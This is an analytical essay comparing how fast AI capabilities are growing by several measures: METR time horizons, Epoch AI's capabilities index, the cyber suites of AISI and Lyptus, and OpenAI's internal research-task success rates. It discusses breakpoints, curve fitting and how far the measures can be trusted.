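*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also fits a bent line to METR's record-setting models, but puts the change in February or March 2024. A commenter with experience of the method warned that such break points are rarely stable. The post's author then refitted the line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break was in late April 2024, but in 5% of the fits the break came at the start of 2023 or earlier.

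OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, so if the pace changed in April, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. But the ECI data don't clearly show which date is right. The line explains 96.5% of the variation in Epoch AI's 17 points with the break at 8 April, and 96.0% with the break at 12 September.

### One bent line or two straight ones

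Epoch AI later fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models, using index values from 1 September 2026. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6.

| | One bent line | Two lines by model type |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Slower pace | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
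| Faster pace | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| What changed | the slope, in April 2024 | a jump in September 2024 and a steeper slope |

The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, almost 5 points above the other line's 132.6. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. The bent line can't jump, so it has to start rising faster before September to reach the same level. Part of the apparent speedup in April may therefore come from the bent line's formula.

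But progress among non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, a gain of 0.3 points in almost a year. GPT-4.5 then reached 137.6 in February 2025, 11 points higher after another year. The pace of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. Reasoning models can't directly account for the fast year, because Epoch AI classifies all three models as non-reasoning.

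The flat year is uncertain, though. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so its true position could be several points lower. It may also have been unusually capable for its release date.

Epoch AI's classification is also rough. It treats every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Some models classed as non-reasoning may have benefited from training similar to that of reasoning models. Commenters on the LessWrong post suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet owed its coding skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. If so, the important change in training could have begun before o1-preview without showing up in how models answered.

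### Four measures and eight growth curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on TH1.1, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. For each, Epoch AI compared eight growth curves, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

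Instead of counting parameters, Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later models:

- Fit the curve to all results up to a certain date.
- Predict the results of the following six months and measure the error.
- Add the next result to the data and repeat.

A curve that fits noise usually predicts worse, so this test penalises needless flexibility. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One of them fills in daily values between records, because a company that splits one large improvement into several small releases could otherwise seem to be progressing faster.

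Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines again described all three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Because these lines divide models by type, they give no break date to compare with April or October 2024. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Whether the speed-up was smooth or sudden matters because a change of scale can straighten a smooth curve but can't remove a sudden bend.

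WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch AI suggests the pace may have stayed steady because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

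The three measures that sped up are not independent. FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME are part of both the mathematics index and the ECI. METR uses separate tasks, but most of them also involve programming. Epoch AI points out that computers can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

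*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this objection further. It argues that benchmark design depends partly on the models being tested, so the ECI and METR's time horizon may share a measurement error instead of confirming each other. A shared bias is plausible, because developers can easily train models on the kinds of task that evaluators prefer. But even with this bias, models would still have improved faster at the tasks in the tests, so the speed-up would be real, though narrower than it looks.

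### METR's data and rival growth curves

METR's own trend lines show a speed-up on both suites, with a larger one on TH1.1. On TH1, horizons have doubled 1.8 times as fast since 2024 as over the full period, compared with 2.2 times as fast on TH1.1.

Both ratios are larger than the 40% that Epoch AI found in the TH1 data, partly because METR fits a separate line to the data since 2024. That line doesn't have to meet the earlier one, so it can start from a low point and rise more steeply. But METR's full period includes the fast recent years, which understates the contrast with earlier progress.

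A steeper recent line doesn't show what kind of curve the horizons follow. A Bayesian reanalysis of the TH1.1 results, with models up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, fitted four curves to the logarithm of the horizon:

- A straight line, which means a constant doubling time.
- A quadratic curve, which keeps accelerating.
- A power law, which can accelerate or slow down but accelerated in this fit.
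- A saturating curve, which eventually levels off.

All four predicted left-out results about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067 in its probabilities. Their estimates for the past were close, but their forecasts differed widely. According to the reanalysis, anyone extending the trend must rely mainly on prior beliefs about its shape.

A METR researcher replied that data from older models would help distinguish the curves. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the full period since GPT-2. The reanalysis then added the TH1 results for older models, but the four curves still scored almost the same. The combined data had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. The reanalysis did not test a line with a break on the combined data, so it can't show whether one would have fitted better.

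The near-tie arises partly because the statistical model lets each AI model lie above or below the growth curve. This can offset much of the error in a badly chosen curve and keep predictions of individual task results accurate. Predicting how later models will perform is a harder test, and Epoch AI's version of it favoured a speed-up in the same TH1.1 measure. That result depends heavily on the newest horizons, though, which are also the least certain.

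### A lasting change or a one-time gain

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, argues that the faster pace is real but temporary. It estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, mainly because developers scaled up reinforcement learning. They could do this quickly because reinforcement learning had used only a small part of their computing budgets.

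An invented example shows why such growth is cheap at first. Suppose a developer spends 99 units of computing on ordinary training and 1 on reinforcement learning:

- Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 units to 109.
- Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 199.
- A third tenfold increase raises the total to 1,099.

The first step raises the total budget by 9%, the second nearly doubles it, and the third multiplies it by more than five. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget. According to the post, horizons should therefore return to a doubling time of about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

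Even a temporary speed-up would permanently raise the trend line. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives almost seven doublings, while one of seven months gives about three and a half. Horizons would end up roughly ten times as long as on the old trend, a lead of about two years. That lead would remain after the doubling time returned to seven months.

A temporary speed-up looks the same as a lasting one until it ends. A formula with only one break can't describe a return to the old pace, so analysts would need to allow for a second break and have results from enough later models to estimate it. The METR data are poorly suited to this because the forecast slowdown falls in the years when models saturated the test suite.

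The ECI shows no slowdown up to the summer of 2026. The frontier rose 11.5 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was also slightly above the trend line. These results count against the idea that reasoning models brought only a single jump. They are weaker evidence about the timing of a later slowdown, because the slowdown described in the post could come as late as 2027 and Epoch AI may still revise the newest values.

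One commenter on the post saw signs in METR's 80% horizons that progress had returned to normal earlier. The horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning grew, and return to their previous slope after o3. But a few failures on easy tasks, like those of Claude Opus 4.6, can considerably lower a strong model's 80% horizon, so such failures may partly explain the apparent slowdown.

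The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that much of the recent progress came from letting models use more computing power for each answer. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task. If Ord is right, the faster pace would end when users won't pay for even longer reasoning. The harness would also be part of the explanation, because its token budget limits how long a model can reason during a test.

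Others expect reinforcement learning to bring a second speed-up. They argue that developers have so far trained models on poor practice tasks, and that better ones would produce another large jump. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that this is unlikely to push progress well above the current trend. Developers may instead need better practice tasks, among other things, to keep up the present pace.

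AI systems could also speed up progress by helping to develop their successors, but this is an unlikely cause of a change in 2024 because coding agents that could do a substantial part of a researcher's work arrived only later. If these agents start to speed up research, the trend line should steepen again, and analysts will have to distinguish that change from the one they have already found.

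## Whether different measures give the same rate of progress

METR, Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measure AI progress in different ways, and all three have found that frontier models are improving quickly. Expressed as doubling times, most of their recent estimates fall between three and six months. This agreement is weaker evidence the more the measures have in common.

### What agreement can show

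Agreement between two measures is evidence only against errors they don't share. If two evaluators estimate a doubling time with equally large but unrelated errors, the average of their estimates has a standard error 29% smaller than that of either estimate alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is only 5% smaller.

Some measures share data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values from METR, so its trend is not an independent measurement. METR also used Epoch AI's mathematics and science results when it looked for time horizons in other fields, and the ECI uses the same kind of results. Two suites with no tasks in common can still share a bias, for example if both teams overestimate how long people need for the longest tasks.

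Almost every measure also tests the same few dozen models. This is fine for measuring how fast those models improved. But if a company releases an unusually strong model, all the charts will rise together, and their agreement will be weak evidence about whether the faster pace will last.

### Converting the ECI into hours

Ho and colleagues compared their capability index with METR's time horizons. They took the models that had both values, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of them, and tested the line on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation among the held-out models (R² = 0.85). With the horizon in minutes and capability C on the index's original scale, the formula is

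horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Applied to the capabilities that Ho and colleagues list, it gives these horizons, shown here next to METR's measurements from its first suite:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 min | 9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
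| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The formula gets the broad rise right. It implies a doubling time of 157 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 188 days on METR's first suite and 148 days on its second. It is much worse at comparing models released around the same time. Claude Opus 4 and o3 came out about a month apart. The formula gives o3 a horizon two and a half times as long as Claude Opus 4's, but METR measured a difference of only 9%.

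An R² of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds because newer models do better on almost everything, so any two measures of ability will correlate across several years of releases. The formula's errors in the table also follow a pattern, with predictions too low for both Claude models and too high for o1, o3 and GPT-5. METR's tasks are nearly all software work, which suits Claude models.

Single benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well than the index did. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. That is odd for a test of software repair, and is probably due more to the small number of models than to the benchmark.

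Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier grows by 0.55 units a year. According to the formula, horizons then grow by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, doubling every 4.1 months. They give a doubling time of about 5 months in their main text, but 4 in a footnote where they do this calculation. Their 95% interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months, so 5 months is at the slow end.

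Neither figure independently confirms METR's doubling time, because the 3.69 was fitted to METR's own time horizons. If METR's suite exaggerated growth by a fifth, the 3.69 would also be about a fifth too high, and the converted doubling time would be too short by the same proportion. The index still provides separate evidence that models improved steadily on other tests.

On the ECI's published scale, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points. The futurist Ramez Naam reports in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Epoch AI's rule of thumb is about 5 points. The formula predates the Bayesian version of the index in Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), so it needs refitting before anyone applies it to current values.

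### Predicting two horizons before METR measured them

In February 2026, a forecaster used a similar conversion to predict METR's results for two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, refitted the capability scale on ten difficult ones, and related the scale to the time horizons of eight models from 2025.

The two new models had only a few scores each and shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Opus still came out far ahead in the fit, mostly because it scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark included. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published the results that made their models look good, and guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

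Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Refitting the scale with this model included lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither had any new results. Gemini ranked above both, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

The prediction of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 is well below METR's corrected figure of 12 hours, but close to the 8 hours 20 minutes that METR gets with one common slope for all models. Because both the prediction and the measurement are uncertain, we can't tell from a gap of this size which was wrong.

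### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in software, competition mathematics and science questions were mostly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. On tests of computer use, where a model has to click through websites and programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR estimated with a different method, grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

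The 50-fold gap in level for computer use is equal to 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is nearly two years, which is consistent with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind.

The similar growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because METR had to borrow a number from its own suite. When a benchmark publishes only an overall percentage, nobody can work out both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. For those benchmarks METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.87 in the formula given earlier for time horizons. Here is what that assumption can do:

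- Every task on an invented benchmark takes a person 30 minutes, and over 20 months the best score rises from 12% to 88%.
- With a slope of 0.87, the horizon grows from 3 minutes to 5 hours. That is 6.6 doublings, or one every three months.
- If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon grows only from 9.5 to 95 minutes, or one doubling every six months.

METR could estimate the real slope on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found that it was much steeper than the assumed one. Using the assumed slope made the estimates of the best models' time horizons and the growth rate too high.

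In some fields, the length of the material is a poor measure of its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because long videos aren't much harder than short ones. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison. It also warns that people may write benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is across all kinds of work.

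Time horizons that people outside METR have estimated from WeirdML doubled about every five months, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Cybersecurity

AISI's time-horizon measure is one of the better checks on METR's because AISI built it with its own tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the suite, in which models find and exploit security weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

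In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government quoted in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

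That last step is hard to interpret because the suite had reached its ceiling. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The two models are clearly better than earlier ones, but these tasks can't show by how much. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

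Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. The limit keeps failures in the data and applies equally to all models, but it means the trend measures what models can do within that limit. AISI found in other tests that recent models benefit more from larger token budgets than older models do, so a higher limit would probably have given a steeper trend, as long as the tasks could still distinguish between the models.

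The safety research firm Lyptus Research measured AI models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks with ten security professionals, using a 50% success threshold and a budget of two million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly three hours, a quarter of METR's estimate for the model.

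These are the recent rates side by side:

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1.1 suite, 50% horizon | since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| METR's data, 80% horizon, as AISI estimates it | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| ECI, converted with the formula above | since 2023 | 4.1 months |
| AISI's cyber suite, 80% horizon | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus's cyber tasks, 50% horizon | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

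All five estimates show fast growth, but the differences between them are larger than they look in months. With a doubling time of 2.9 months, horizons grow about 17-fold in a year, while with 5.7 months they grow about 4-fold. The first two rows both use METR's data, yet changing the threshold, models and dates makes almost as much difference as switching to another team's tasks. Over the longer period since 2019, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 6.5 months, and Lyptus gives 9.8 months.

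Two versions of the same index can also seem to disagree because their rates cover different periods. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT. Most of the gap disappears when the periods match. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Epoch AI's public values rose by 15 to 16 points a year, depending on whether Astra's value is 166 or 167.

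A single overall rate can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. If the two scales are comparable, Astra is about five months further along in mathematics than in software.

### What happened on OpenAI's own research tasks

Apart from the self-driving data, all the evidence so far comes from tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives success rates for real requests that its researchers made to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the report excluded uncertain outcomes and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. According to the report, success rates "generally increased" from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least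 one human intervention.

Naam read the same data as a warning about the trend lines. On tasks of under 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes for the whole period and found July close to the average. The ECI rule of thumb would give GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long.

OpenAI extended the series in November with a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's update in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for unclear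 requests and faulty tools, and Google's at nine minutes. He finds the ECI-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, and argues that the gap is growing.

### The threshold

The published percentages are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. Treat the tasks in each group as if they all took the middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw an S-curve through the two success rates:

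| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The horizon doubles in about 5 months at a 50% threshold, in line with the tests, but takes about 19 months at an 80% threshold. Most of the improvement came on longer tasks, so Naam can be right that the 80% horizon hardly moved, and OpenAI can also be right that agents got better.

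The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the calculation. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, but the 50% horizon would barely change. However, Naam's estimate, which also uses results from short tasks, gives the same 16 minutes, so the flattening is probably real.

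A curve can flatten for reasons that have little to do with ability. If one request in ten is impossible or too vague, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.66, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a third of what it would be on clear requests alone. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this. Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect, because some tasks labelled as ten minutes take an hour. Agents may also be careless on short jobs, which would matter a lot to anyone who wants to run them unsupervised.

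### The tasks

METR's hours measure how long a task takes a skilled newcomer to the code, who may need 5 to 18 times as long as someone who maintains it. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, we would expect a gap of that size between the two measures.

At a 50% success rate, the October horizon of about 2.2 hours is a fifth of the 11.3 hours METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard rule. That fivefold gap is at the low end of that range. At an 80% success rate, Naam cites a METR estimate of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 12 times his 15 minutes for OpenAI's agents. This gap is also within the range, though it compares models from different companies. The larger gaps, 33-fold and 41-fold, depend on extending the ECI rule to models beyond what METR's suite can measure, so the extrapolation may account for part of them.

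The mix of tasks makes the growth rate harder to trust than the level. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for inference, the software that runs finished models. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of requests and inference code made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. The measured rise could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust them.

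### What the real tasks say about the trend lines

Naam makes a good case that a METR horizon is not the length of job an AI agent can reliably do at work, and METR says much the same. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* had already pointed to simple computer tasks that took people a median of under two minutes. The best systems at the time failed them more than half the time, even though METR's horizons were then far longer.

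His stronger claim, that real ability is growing much more slowly than the tests suggest, depends on the 80% threshold and on seven to ten months of data from one company. Google's figures cover a single period, so they can't show a rate. His explanation for the difference, that tests favour work a machine can grade, is still plausible. OpenAI could test it by publishing monthly success rates for each type of request, using the same kinds of task every month.
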